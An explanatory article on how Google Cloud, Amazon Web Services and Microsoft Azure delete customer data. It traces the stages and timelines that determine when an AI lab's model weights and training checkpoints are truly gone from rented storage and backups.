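# Deleting AI model weights from third-party clouds: provider deletion processes and contractual guarantees

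## Where a lab's model weights sit on a rented cloud, and what deleting them means

Deleting AI model weights from a third-party cloud means removing every copy of a trained model from computers that its developer rents from another company. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a complete copy of them can run the model. AI labs, the companies that train the largest models, do much of that training in data centers run by cloud providers such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A lab can order a set of weights deleted, but the provider has to do most of the deleting.

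A lab may delete a model's weights because it is leaving a provider, is retiring the model, or has decided that the model is too dangerous to keep. Whether the weights are gone afterwards depends on how many places hold a copy and what the provider's systems do when they receive a delete command.

### Weights and checkpoints

Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, the learned numbers. Each parameter takes 2 bytes in the usual 16-bit format, so a model with one trillion parameters takes 2 TB, which fits on a single solid-state drive.

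A lab in the middle of training has to save a good deal more than that. An algorithm called the optimizer adjusts every weight after each batch of data, and Adam, a very common one, needs three extra numbers per parameter: a 32-bit master copy of the weight, and two running averages that summarize how earlier batches pushed it. Those take 4 bytes each. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, set out the sum:

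2 + (4 + 4 + 4) = 14 bytes per parameter

At 14 bytes per parameter, a saved training state, called a checkpoint, takes up 14 TB for a model with one trillion parameters. The lab can't shrink the checkpoint by leaving out the optimizer's part because, as *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains, training cannot restart properly without it. *BitSnap* (2025), a paper on compressing checkpoints, gives 2.3 TB for a checkpoint of GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, which is close to the 2.45 TB that the 14-byte rule predicts.

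Four of the twelve extra bytes are a second, higher-precision copy of the weights, stored in the optimizer files. So if a lab deletes only the compact 2 TB file, anyone who finds the optimizer files can still rebuild the model.

Checkpoints also pile up, because large training runs crash often and the standard defence is to save frequently. Han and colleagues cite 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3, of which 419 were unexpected failures, or nearly eight a day. A checkpoint from the last days of a run is probably almost as good as the finished model, so deleting only the final weights would leave several near-duplicates behind.

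A checkpoint also consists of multiple files. Training software splits the model across many accelerators (the chips, mostly GPUs, that do the computation), and each process saves its own piece, called a shard. Running the model requires a full set of shards, and whoever deletes the checkpoint has to account for all of them.

### The path of one checkpoint

When a lab trains the trillion-parameter model above, the weights start out in the accelerators' own memory. Holding 2 TB takes about 25 chips with 80 GB each, but a large run uses thousands, partly because several replicas of the model work on different batches at the same time. The lab's training software controls this memory and constantly overwrites it, and the memory loses its contents when the power is cut.

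The weights are also held in the main memory of the machines that house the chips. TierCheck, a system built by Han and colleagues, frequently saves recent changes to the model in this memory and in that of a neighbouring machine. Less often, it sends a full checkpoint to remote storage, and it clears the copies in memory only once the matching full checkpoint has been saved there. The test cluster had 16 GPUs and the largest model had 40 billion parameters, so a frontier lab's own system may look quite different in detail. But the lab's software would still give the delete command and carry it out, without the provider's involvement.

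Some systems also write checkpoints to the machine's own disk, which keeps its contents when the power goes off. While the lab rents the machine, its engineers can delete these files, and the operating system frees the space. Once the lab hands the machine back, it can no longer reach the disk, and only the provider can wipe anything left on it.

Many clusters also have a shared file system, such as Lustre or Ceph, which looks like one enormous disk to every machine but is made up of many storage servers. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the team behind the open model Apertus sent its checkpoints to high-capacity hard disks, kept the faster solid-state storage for other data, and spread files in stripes over several storage targets. Alps is a research supercomputer, not a commercial cloud, but labs can run the same kind of file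 system on rented machines. On a shared file system, the lab's engineers issue the delete command, and whoever runs the file system carries it out. That is the lab if it installed the software itself, or the provider if the lab rents the file system as a finished service.

A lab can move checkpoints it means to keep to object storage, such as Amazon S3, where customers store files in containers called buckets and reach them over the network. Once the checkpoints are there, the lab can only request their deletion. In a description last updated in May 2024, Google Cloud explains that a customer can do this by deleting a bucket through a web console or a typed command, or by shutting down a whole project and everything in it. Google's software then carries out the deletion. Google can also start a deletion itself, for instance when a customer relationship ends.

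The provider keeps replicas of each stored object so that a failed disk or data center doesn't destroy the file. Google may store these copies locally, regionally or globally, depending on the lab's settings, and its systems move data between facilities when conditions change. The lab's delete command specifies only the object, so the provider's systems have to find and remove every copy.

The last layer is the backups, which Google makes by taking periodic snapshots of its live systems. One customer's checkpoint is a small part of a large snapshot, and the lab can't delete it from there itself. The provider retires old snapshots on a schedule and overwrites them with new ones.

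### What "deleted" can mean

Google Cloud divides this storage into two kinds. *Active storage* is the live systems, which hold several replicas of the customer's data. *Backup storage* is the snapshots Google keeps for disaster recovery. A file deleted from active storage can remain in backup storage for some time.

Even within active storage, deletion usually happens in stages, which Google Cloud publishes. *Soft deletion* hides the data but leaves it restorable for a while, in case someone deleted it by mistake. Google Cloud notes in its soft deletion documentation that deleting a bucket does not permanently delete the objects in it. Users can no longer list the objects, but a user who restores the bucket can then restore them too. This is also a risk for a lab with a dangerous model, because an intruder with the right account permissions could restore the deleted weights.

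*Logical deletion* goes further. The system removes its record of the data and marks the space as free, so ordinary requests no longer return the file. The bits may stay on the disk until new data overwrites them. Someone with direct access to the disk could still read them, but Google encrypts customer data at rest, so that person would also need the key.

*Cryptographic erasure* means destroying the key that decrypts the data. The encrypted data can then stay on disks and in backups until it is due for deletion, because nobody can read it without the key. This works even on copies that nobody has located, provided that the same key protects them all and no copy of the key survives.

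*Media sanitization* erases or destroys a whole storage device rather than a single file. When Google retires a hard drive, staff check that it has been overwritten with zeros, and if they can't erase it, they crush or shred it. This is the most final kind of deletion, but it happens when a drive fails or becomes obsolete, and a customer's delete command doesn't make it happen sooner.

A *residual copy* is any full or partial copy that still exists after the lab has asked for deletion. It might be a soft-deleted bucket, a shard left on a returned machine, or a snapshot that won't expire for another three weeks. A provider and a lab can both say in good faith that the weights are deleted but mean different things.

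### Why a residual copy matters

Labs have treated the theft of weights as a serious risk for some years. The usual starting point is a 2024 report from RAND, an American research institute, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined how attackers might steal them. The report covers 38 distinct attack vectors and five security levels, for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to the summary in *Securing AI Model Weights* from Irregular, co-author Dan Lahav's company.

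The law firm Hogan Lovells includes in its list of attack categories extra copies of the weights that become vulnerable because nobody monitors them properly. Copies left behind after deletion fit that description. A lab can log every access to weights it knows about and raise an alarm when something looks odd, but it has no reason to keep looking once it believes the weights are gone. It may never have been able to monitor copies on a provider's backup system.

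Provider staff with access to the storage systems may still be able to reach the copy, and so may an intruder who breaks into those systems. A court can also order a company to preserve or hand over data it still has.

Someone who found the copy could almost certainly run it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that users can run openly published weights on their own machines or on rented ones, out of the developer's sight. The same is true of stolen weights. A model's size offers some protection, since a 2 TB model needs about a rack of expensive chips to run at full precision, but those chips can be rented too.

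More recent events suggest that the labs take the threat seriously. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock-market listing that it had delayed the main training of a new base model by more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of weights and other intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. It also warned investors in the filing about state-backed hackers and insiders with access to its systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A lab that rents storage is exposed to the provider's insiders as well as its own.

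RAND has since extended its framework from weights to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. Its researchers say insights are harder to contain because they are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, whereas a lab can centralize and secure its weights. That is true in principle, but less obviously so for a lab that spreads its work over half a dozen clouds.

### Who rents from whom

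Anthropic is one such lab. It trains its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* (April 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company's amended filing sets minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, which Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of up to $86 billion for Nvidia chips at two smaller clouds, Nscale and Lambda.

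Several of these cloud providers have other interests in Anthropic. After its listing in November 2026, Amazon held 14.7% of Anthropic's capital stock and Google 13.7%, in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Microsoft bought shares in the private placement that accompanied the listing (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). All three also compete with Anthropic in AI, as does SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. In its filing, Anthropic described the big cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". These interests can conflict, because a shareholder loses money if Claude's weights leak, but a competitor could learn a lot from them.

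OpenAI's arrangements are harder to document because it has no public filing of its own. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an unaudited tally by the newsletter AIStockWire, lists contracts of about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, plus another large sum for Amazon. Oracle said in November 2026 that its OpenAI contract was fully funded, as Dina (2026) reports in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*. Microsoft is both a supplier to OpenAI and a major shareholder in it. OpenAI also used Google Cloud as of January 2026, according to Sowa in *Gigant zmienia strategię. Nowa faza rozwoju*, a Polish report that draws on CNBC, so it too rents from a direct competitor.

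These contracts show where a lab buys computing power, but not necessarily where its weights are. A provider might host training runs, only the finished model as it answers customers' questions (which still requires a full copy of the weights), or neither. The list of providers is also incomplete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found a commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai that only Akamai had named. CoreWeave's tie to Anthropic appeared in neither company's filings, only in CoreWeave's press releases and an investor slide deck. An outsider would therefore have to ask Anthropic which machines it rents before checking that a Claude model was gone from all of them.

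## Google Cloud's published deletion process, stage by stage

Google Cloud deletes customers' data in four stages. The customer requests the deletion, Google holds the data for a while in case the request was a mistake, its systems remove the data from active storage, and the old backups expire. Google commits to finishing all four stages within "about six months (180 days)". Model weights go through the same process as any other customer data.

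### The deletion request

A lab can delete a single bucket or shut down a whole project, which is Google Cloud's container for a customer's buckets, machines and databases. If the lab no longer knows which buckets hold copies of a checkpoint, shutting down the project is safer, as long as the project holds nothing the lab wants to keep. Shutting down one project does not delete copies in the lab's other projects.

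Closing an account may delete less than the lab expects. When an engineer deletes a Google account, Google deletes only the projects that the engineer owned alone and that were outside any organization. A shared project outside an organization remains until every owner has left it or deleted their account. To remove its whole organization, the lab has to delete the Google Workspace or Cloud Identity account it uses to manage staff logins.

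*Deleting your data in Google Cloud Platform* (Chiang, 2018) explains that Google confirms a deletion request by marking the data as deleted and removing it from the customer's interface. The lab gets this confirmation while all the replicas and backups still exist.

### Soft deletion

When a lab shuts down a project, Google's software looks up the project number and broadcasts a suspension signal to every product that holds something under that number. Compute Engine, the service that rents out virtual machines, suspends the project's operations. In Bigtable, a database service, the project's tables enter a recovery period of up to 30 days. When that period ends, Google broadcasts a second signal to start logical deletion. It then waits for each product to acknowledge the signal and repeats it if necessary. Without the repeats, a product that missed the signal might keep its data indefinitely.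 Google doesn't specify whether a product acknowledges the signal when it starts deleting or when it has finished.

Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* describes the same 30 days in stronger terms. It says that the project's status is DELETE_REQUESTED for 30 days, during which an owner can restore it, and that Google has then "permanently deleted" the project and all its resources. But logical deletion only begins on day 30, so "permanently" probably means that the customer can no longer get the project back. Google's support page *Create, shut down, and restore projects*, however, says that after the 30 days, the time to complete deletion may vary with the project's billing and the services it used.

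Checkpoints in Cloud Storage, Google's object storage service, come under a separate soft-delete setting. Google introduced it in March 2024 and turned it on for all new and existing buckets, according to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*. The default retention period is seven days, but a lab can set it to anything from 7 to 90 days, or to zero, which turns the feature off. During this period, nobody can read a deleted object without restoring it first.

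Soft delete protects customers from accidental and malicious deletion, so Google doesn't let a lab permanently delete a soft-deleted object before the retention period ends. This is a sensible defence against ransomware, but it's awkward for a lab that wants to destroy a dangerous model immediately.

To avoid the wait, the lab should turn off soft delete, allow at least 30 seconds for the change to spread through the system, and only then delete the weights, according to Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete*. Objects deleted before the change stay for the full original period. If the lab chose a long soft-delete period, shutting down the project may shorten the wait, because Google Cloud then keeps buckets for the soft-delete period or the project's recovery window, whichever is shorter. This would apparently cut a 90-day wait to about 30 days, but it wouldn't shorten the seven-day default.

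Other bucket settings can delay deletion further:

- With Object Versioning on, deleting a file only turns it into an older version. The lab has to delete that version too, and the soft-delete period starts at the second deletion.
- Bucket Lock and Object Retention Lock block deletion altogether until a retention period has passed. The soft-delete period comes on top.
- Restoring a soft-deleted object creates a new live copy and leaves the soft-deleted one in place until its time is up. An intruder who restored a checkpoint would therefore leave the bucket with two.

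Soft deletion also makes it expensive to save checkpoints frequently. Noer and Roth (2024), in *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale*, point out that even if an object is deleted after one hour, Google keeps it for another seven days and bills the customer for that time. Suppose a lab saves a 14 TB checkpoint every hour and deletes each one when the next arrives. Besides the one checkpoint the lab means to keep, the bucket would hold 168 soft-deleted ones, totaling about 2,350 TB. These would cost about $47,000 a month at the list price Noer and Roth use ($0.02 per gigabyte per month). Google Cloud recommends keeping short-lived files in buckets with soft delete turned off, and a lab that watches its storage bill has probably done so.

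Google also sells a faster form of Cloud Storage that keeps a bucket in the same zone as the chips. Google Cloud's *Rapid Bucket* documentation lists saving checkpoints among the main uses of this storage. These buckets don't support soft delete, Object Versioning or retention locks. This makes it easier to delete a checkpoint than in a bucket with soft delete, because there is no recovery window that the lab or an intruder could use.

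### Logical deletion from active storage

After any recovery period, Google's systems start removing the data from active storage. Google Cloud says removal is usually complete about two months after the request. Most of that time is spent waiting for routine maintenance.

In most products, new data gradually overwrites the freed space. This is slow in Bigtable, for example, because it stores many entries together in very large tables, and overwriting one deleted entry means rewriting the surrounding data that customers still want. If 1 GB of a 1 TB table is deleted data, clearing it means rewriting the other 999 GB. Doing that after each deletion request would be very inefficient, so Google lets deleted entries build up and clears them together at regular intervals. Garbage collection finds the data that nothing refers to any more, and a major compaction rewrites the tables without it.

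Two months is typically enough for two major garbage-collection cycles, which suggests that one cycle takes about a month. Google doesn't explain why it allows for two. Presumably a cycle can miss data deleted just after it starts, and the next cycle removes it.

In Cloud Storage, Google also uses cryptographic erasure, so it can complete logical deletion before new data has overwritten every old block. It encrypts each chunk of an object with a separate key, and Google Cloud gives the usual chunk size as 256 KB to 8 MB. A 14 TB checkpoint would then have between 1.75 million and 55 million keys. Destroying them makes the checkpoint unreadable without affecting other customers' files. But Google doesn't publish a time for this step, so a lab can't tell whether it happens within minutes of the soft-delete period ending or weeks later.

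The deletion page presents Cloud Storage as the exception among the compute, storage and database products, which seems out of date, or at least too simple. According to Google Cloud's *Encrypt disks with customer-supplied encryption keys*, Google discards the keys when a customer deletes a Persistent Disk, a virtual disk attached to a rented machine over the network. These instructions are for customers who bring their own keys, so it's less clear whether the same holds for every other disk. They also cover Local SSDs, the fast drives inside the machine. Google holds the keys for these drives and deletes the keys when the virtual machine ends.

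Anything a lab leaves on a Local SSD should therefore be unreadable once it hands the machine back, even before anyone wipes the drive. But Compute Engine encrypts Persistent Disk snapshots under separate keys, so deleting a disk wouldn't make its snapshots unreadable, and the lab also has to delete any it took.

### Expiry from backups

Google takes its backup snapshots every day, week and month, and a checkpoint stays in each one until the whole snapshot expires.

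Once the data is gone from active storage, new snapshots no longer include it. But logical deletion can take two months, and Google doesn't state whether its snapshots exclude data already marked for deletion. If they don't, the last snapshot containing the checkpoint could be taken two months after the delete command, and would then have to expire within about four months to meet the 180-day limit.

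That is hard to reconcile with the original description of the process. In the white paper on which the current page is based, Google Cloud (2018) stated that its backup systems preserve snapshots for up to 180 days. A snapshot taken on day 60 and kept for 180 days would last until day 240. Possible explanations are that the longest-lived snapshots leave out data marked for deletion, that Google destroys the keys first, or that the white paper's summary is loosely worded. The current page no longer has that summary and gives no lifetime for an individual snapshot.

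Expiry doesn't immediately destroy the data either, because the encrypted bits stay in place until a later backup overwrites them.

Cryptographic erasure could also close this gap, but Google Cloud says only that it "might occur" before a backup expires. Its effect would also depend on whether the snapshots contain copies of the keys. Google Cloud (2024) says its default encryption stores each chunk's encrypted key near the chunk, so a snapshot could plausibly capture both.

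### How Google retires disks

Data can also leave a data center on a physical disk. Google tracks every drive with barcodes and asset tags from purchase to destruction, and it guards the exits with metal detectors, cameras and other barriers. A drive can fail a performance test at any time, so a drive holding part of a deleted checkpoint might be due for retirement on day 3, long before garbage collection reaches that data.

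Google overwrote or shredded retired drives for almost twenty years. Its deletion page still describes this method, but the company has started to replace it. In *The future of media sanitization at Google*, Pescitelli (2025), who directs information security for Google's data centers, announced that the company would begin moving to cryptographic erasure for whole drives in November 2025. He argued that modern drives are too large and complex for overwriting to remain practical. He also wanted to shred fewer drives, since Google can reuse a drive once its encryption keys are deleted. He gave no end date for the transition, so Google may currently be using both the old and new methods.

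The change makes a retired drive harder to check. Anyone can read an overwritten drive and see whether it contains only zeros. A cryptographically erased drive is full of data that looks random, and reading it can't show whether a copy of the key survives somewhere else. Checking the erasure therefore means verifying that the keys were deleted. Pescitelli said Google has independent mechanisms for this, but he didn't describe how they work.

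For a lab, this is mostly a second line of defence. Google encrypts data in its storage systems and again on the drive, with different keys, so a thief with one drive would need both keys and the other drives that hold the rest of the checkpoint.

### Which times are commitments

Google uses the word "commits" for only one of its published times, the 180 days for the whole process. Marking data for deletion within 24 hours is a "goal", and a recovery period of up to 30 days "might apply". Deletion from active storage "generally takes" about two months, and the backup cycle "is designed to" expire deleted data within six months. If a checkpoint were still in active storage on day 100, its deletion would be later than usual, but Google would not have broken its published commitment.

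The page isn't a contract, and it opens with a notice that Google's policies and systems may change. Google's binding promises are in its data processing addendum.

Google Cloud publishes a more exact timeline for deleting conversations with its data agents, which are chatbots that answer questions about a company's data. It gives a 30-day soft-deletion period and a limit of 63 days for the whole deletion. This is close to the two months it gives for active storage in general, but it is a stated limit for a specific product. A similar limit for Cloud Storage would be much more useful to a lab than a timeline qualified by "generally".

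The general figures are also old, since the 2018 white paper gives the same four stages and times in nearly the same words. Google last updated the current page in May 2024, and the same text was still online in September 2026. The page still cites Revision 1 of the US guideline on wiping storage media, and it doesn't mention the new way of retiring disks.

Google's storage systems may still run on the schedule they had in 2018, or the figures may always have had enough slack that nobody has needed to change them. Either way, a lab should read them as upper estimates, since its own checkpoint could be deleted much sooner.

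### One deleted checkpoint, day by day

Suppose a lab deletes a 14 TB checkpoint from a Cloud Storage bucket with default settings, no versioning and no locks. The table shows what happens to the checkpoint from the delete command onwards.

| Time after the command | What happens to the checkpoint | How firmly Google states the time |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | It disappears from normal listings, but a user with the right permissions can restore it | Marking is typically immediate; 24 hours is a goal |
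| Day 7 | The restore window closes and logical deletion can begin | A product setting |
| Some time after day 7 | Google destroys the keys for its chunks | No published time |
| About day 60 | Logical deletion from active storage is complete | What "generally" happens |
| By day 180 | The last backup that contains it expires | Backups are "designed to" meet this; 180 days is also the overall commitment |
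| No set date | Google retires the drives that held it | Depends on the drive |

The lab can restore the checkpoint only until day 7. After that, an intruder who has only the lab's passwords can't restore it either. The remaining risk comes from people or software with access to Google's internal systems, and it falls sharply once Google destroys the keys. Google doesn't publish when that happens, though for a dangerous model it is probably the most important date on the timeline.

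If the lab turned off soft delete beforehand, there would be no restore window and logical deletion could begin almost immediately. The two-month and 180-day figures would not change.

It is unclear whether the 180 days include the soft-delete period. Google Cloud requires each product's recovery period to fit within the overall timeline, which suggests that the 180 days run from the original deletion command. A 90-day soft-delete period would then leave 90 days for logical deletion and all the backups. But a customer who chooses 90 days has in effect asked Google to keep the data, so Google could reasonably start counting when that period ends, and the last backup might survive until day 270. With the default seven-day period, the deadline would be day 180 on the first reading and day 187 on the second.

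## What Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and the GPU clouds publish about deletion

Amazon and Microsoft publish less than Google about what happens between a delete command and the destruction of the last copy. Amazon explains how it keeps deleted data away from other customers, but its security white paper, privacy FAQ and account-closure instructions give no deadline for removing that data. Microsoft sets a deadline for removing data after a customer ends a subscription, but for files deleted during a subscription it has given only a typical removal time, in a 2017 blog post.

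### Deleting an object from Amazon S3

Every object in Amazon S3 has a public name, which S3 maps to the places where it stores the data. When a customer deletes the object, S3 removes this mapping. The removal starts immediately and generally takes several seconds to spread through the system, according to *Overview of Security Processes* (2016), a white paper from Amazon Web Services (AWS). After that, nobody can reach the object remotely, and S3 reclaims the space for other data.

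This is logical deletion with no soft deletion before it. A lab that wants to destroy a dangerous model is better off here than with Google's default settings, because an intruder with stolen passwords has no seven-day window to restore the weights. But Amazon gives no maximum time for reclaiming the space or for then overwriting the old data. S3 keeps each object on multiple devices in multiple facilities, and new data may reach some of those devices much later than others.

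Encryption could make that delay harmless. In 2016, S3 could already encrypt each object with its own key and keep the keys on different machines from the data, but the white paper doesn't mention whether S3 destroys the key when a customer deletes the object. Kenneth Hartman, a security consultant, claims in TechTarget's *How Azure, AWS, Google handle data destruction in the cloud* that Amazon and Microsoft use cryptographic erasure on customers' data but don't advertise it. He cites no document for this, so a lab shouldn't rely on it.

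The lab's own settings can also leave copies behind. S3 offers versioning, as Google does. AWS's *DeleteObject* explains that to delete a particular version permanently, the lab has to give its version ID, so a clean-up script that works only from file names would miss the older versions. Emptying the lab's S3 buckets would not remove a copy that an engineer had uploaded directly to Glacier, Amazon's archive service. In 2016 Glacier accepted archives of up to 40 TB, large enough for a 14 TB checkpoint.

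Amazon does narrow down where copies of a lab's weights could be. It says in AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* that it won't move or copy customers' content outside the regions they choose, unless a service they use or the law requires it. The same page defines customer content to include the "computational results" that customers derive from their data on AWS. Weights trained on AWS should therefore count as the lab's content, even though the lab never uploaded them.

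As for who could read the leftover data, AWS says it prohibits remote access by its staff and designs its systems to prevent it, with exceptions for customer requests, fraud and abuse, and legal obligations. On the same page, AWS lists FSx for Lustre, a rented version of the Lustre file system, among the services whose data customers can delete, but it gives no time limit for that deletion either.

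### Deleting a disk volume

Amazon's Elastic Block Store (EBS) provides virtual disks, called volumes, that rented machines access over the network. When a customer deletes data, Amazon marks the storage blocks as unallocated and keeps the physical drive in service, according to *Decommission Data and Media Securely* by the security company Tenable. Tenable took this from an Amazon best-practices paper that AWS has since archived.

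Hartman quotes Amazon as saying that it wipes a deleted volume "immediately before reuse", so that the next customer can be sure the wipe is complete. He considers this sensible because it is efficient and wears out solid-state drives more slowly. But it gives the next customer a clean disk without promptly erasing the previous customer's data, which could in principle stay there for a year if nobody needed the space.

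Amazon has also changed its description of the wipe. The 2017 edition of AWS's *Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud* said that the company overwrote the blocks of deleted volumes with zeros before allocating them to another account. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* now says that the blocks contain either zeros or "cryptographically pseudorandom data" before any customer uses them. The change probably reflects wider use of encryption, since an encrypted block looks like random noise once its key is gone.

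An AWS support engineer demonstrates the effect in AWS re:Post's *Why Your Fresh EBS Volume Shows Data (But Your Snapshot Doesn't)*. The engineer attached a new 100 GB volume, read its raw contents and found bytes that looked like data. But a snapshot of the volume contained no blocks, because EBS records which blocks a customer has written and copies only those. After the engineer wrote 10 MB to the volume, the next snapshot contained 20 blocks of 512 KB, exactly the amount written.

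So the strange bytes were not a previous customer's files. The engineer adds that Amazon cryptographically erases blocks before reuse and gives each volume unique keys, but the experiment tested neither claim. It showed only that a new volume counts as empty, so it doesn't establish what happened to the data on an old one.

Amazon lets customers overwrite a volume themselves, using whatever method their own rules require, and says that these writes carry through to the underlying storage. A lab that does this before deleting the volume doesn't have to wait for Amazon's wipe, which depends on when the next customer arrives. At 1 GB per second, overwriting a 14 TB checkpoint would take about four hours. Some remnants may survive inside solid-state drives, which often write new data to fresh cells and clear the old ones later, but reading them would require physical access to the drives and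 probably the encryption key.

Overwriting a volume doesn't change its snapshots. After the first snapshot, EBS saves only the blocks that have changed, so later snapshots rely on data saved with earlier ones. If the lab wrote a checkpoint once and never changed it, many snapshots could rely on the same saved copy, and the lab would presumably have to delete them all to remove it.

### Closing an Amazon account

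When a customer closes an account, Amazon keeps the contents for 90 days in case the customer wants to reopen it. Until then, the customer can access the contents only by reopening the account. After 90 days, Amazon permanently closes the account and deletes the contents, according to the version of AWS's *Close an Amazon Web Services account* on Amazon's Chinese documentation site.

The only exception is CloudTrail trails, which deliver records of account activity and don't contain weights. Day 90 is the earliest Amazon would begin deleting a checkpoint that the lab left in the account. Amazon publishes no latest date and doesn't say how long the deletion takes once it starts.

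Amazon tells customers that they don't need to delete anything before closing an account, but a lab with a dangerous model should delete the weights first. Otherwise, for three months after the account closes, anyone who can take it over and reopen it can recover the weights.

A large lab may also have dozens of accounts under one organization. It has to close the member accounts before the management account, and Amazon limits how many it can close in any 30 days. Each closed account then has its own 90-day period.

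### Wiping a rented machine for the next customer

Amazon's deletion process is strongest on what it calls instance stores, the fast drives inside many of its machines. A hardware module on the machine generates a separate encryption key for each customer and each volume, and the key never leaves the module. The module destroys the key when the lab stops or terminates the machine.

Amazon says that nobody can recover the encryption key and that its own staff can't reach the module. The lab can't turn this encryption off or supply its own key. Amazon also resets every block of the drive when the machine stops, so that another customer can't read the old data. A few older machine types have hard disks instead, and Amazon uses one-time keys for those.

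The module is part of the Nitro System, a set of Amazon-designed cards and software that separates customers from the physical machine. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that the unencrypted storage keys exist only in the cards' volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. Terminating the machine therefore cryptographically erases the lab's data on an internal drive at once. Amazon publishes nothing this specific about deleting objects in S3.

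Amazon hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review Nitro, and AWS quotes the firm's conclusion that "as a matter of design" it found no gaps that would compromise Amazon's claims. The reviewers confirmed, among other points, that the design gives Amazon's employees no mechanism for reaching data on internal drives or encrypted EBS volumes. The review is good evidence that the design is sound, but showing that a particular module destroyed a particular key on a particular day would require a record from that machine.

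Amazon's documentation is less clear about memory. On machines with Amazon's own Graviton processors, from the second generation onwards, the hardware encrypts main memory and destroys the keys when the machine reboots or powers down. Recent Intel and AMD processors also encrypt their memory. But Amazon's data protection page for these machines doesn't cover GPU memory. If a provider passes a machine to the next customer without switching it off, something else has to clear that memory, and the page doesn't describe that step.

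Customers can also rent a whole machine with no Amazon software between them and the processor, an arrangement called bare metal. A malicious customer might alter the machine's firmware, the low-level software stored on its chips, so that it copies the next customer's weights. Even a complete disk wipe would not remove the altered firmware.

Amazon uses a Nitro security chip on the main board to stop the main processors from changing the firmware on bare-metal machines. When a machine restarts, another Nitro component checks the firmware before the chip lets the main processors start. Amazon says it immediately removes a machine from service if that component detects changes in its own startup software.

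In AWS's *Data Layer*, Amazon says it decommissions storage devices with techniques from NIST 800-88, the US guideline on media sanitization, and keeps every device that held customer data under its control until then. Like Google, Amazon sanitizes drives this way only at the end of their life.

### Leaving Microsoft Azure

Microsoft is clearest about what happens when a customer leaves. When a paid subscription ends, Microsoft keeps the data for 90 days in an account with limited functions, so the customer can retrieve it or renew. It then disables the account and deletes the data, including cached and backup copies. For services that its contract terms define as in scope, it promises to finish within another 90 days, so the last copy should be gone within 180 days of the subscription ending.

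Microsoft's statement is firmer than anything in Amazon's account-closure instructions, because it covers backups and has an end date. But a lab that cancelled its subscription to destroy a dangerous model might leave the weights intact for three months before Microsoft began deleting them.

The wait may be shorter on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft says in an April 2024 copy of *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription* that it waits 30 to 90 days before permanently deleting the data. Customers can delete the subscription themselves starting seven days after cancelling it. It's unclear how much this speeds up the removal of the underlying data.

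Azure also makes storage read-only after cancellation. The lab can no longer change its files, but someone with the right access might still copy the weights during the wait, which is another reason to delete them before cancelling.

### Deleting a file while an Azure subscription is running

The most detailed account of this case, Microsoft's *Data security Q&A with John Molesky, Azure Security Engineering* (2017), is nearly ten years old. Molesky, a program manager, explains that Azure finds each stored file through an index. When a customer deletes the file, Azure immediately removes its pointer from the index, and the customer can no longer reach the data. The disk sectors become free for reuse, and new data eventually overwrites them. Molesky says this is "rarely more than two days" later.

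Azure keeps three copies of a file in one region and, if the customer chooses geo-redundant storage, three more in a second region. It applies a deletion in the first region before passing it on to the second, and Molesky doesn't say how long the delay is.

He also explains that a lab can't speed this up by overwriting the file. Azure writes all new data in sequence, so a new version of a file goes to a different place on the disk and leaves the old one intact. If a lab filled a checkpoint with zeros, the original weights would still be on the disk for a while. Overwriting does work on an Amazon EBS volume, so a lab that reused its EBS deletion script on Azure could wrongly believe the weights were gone.

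The lab also can't have Microsoft pull out the disks and shred them. Azure spreads each file across many disks that also hold other customers' data, and Molesky says Microsoft can't remove them from service when a customer has put something on Azure that shouldn't be there. He advises deleting the file and letting Azure overwrite it. If a disk fails before then, Microsoft destroys it. On its current page, Microsoft says more loosely that it securely erases or destroys a failed drive before returning it to the manufacturer.

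The two-day figure and Google's two months probably measure different things. Molesky gives a typical time for one storage system, counted from the moment the space becomes free. Google's estimate covers many products, including slow ones such as Bigtable. Hartman notes that Google uses file systems of the same general type as Azure's, so the underlying hardware may behave more alike than you would expect from the figures.

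Microsoft's two-day estimate also dates back to at least 2014, when the company published it in a blog post. Azure is much larger now, and the time to overwrite a sector depends on how full and busy the disks are. The estimate may still be right, but "rarely" doesn't set a maximum, and the figure isn't a safe basis for a lab's planning in 2026.

Azure keeps a deleted storage account, the container that holds a customer's files, for two weeks in case the customer made a mistake, according to Microsoft (2017). Molesky recommends deleting the files individually first, because those deletions take effect at once. Microsoft still lets customers restore a deleted account through Azure's web portal, and an intruder with the same permissions presumably could too.

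Azure also has optional safeguards that can interfere with deletion. Microsoft recommends that customers turn on soft deletion for containers and versioning for files, and lock the storage account against deletion. Molesky describes immediate deletion without mentioning these settings. A lab that followed Microsoft's advice would have to undo some of these protections before it could destroy a model.

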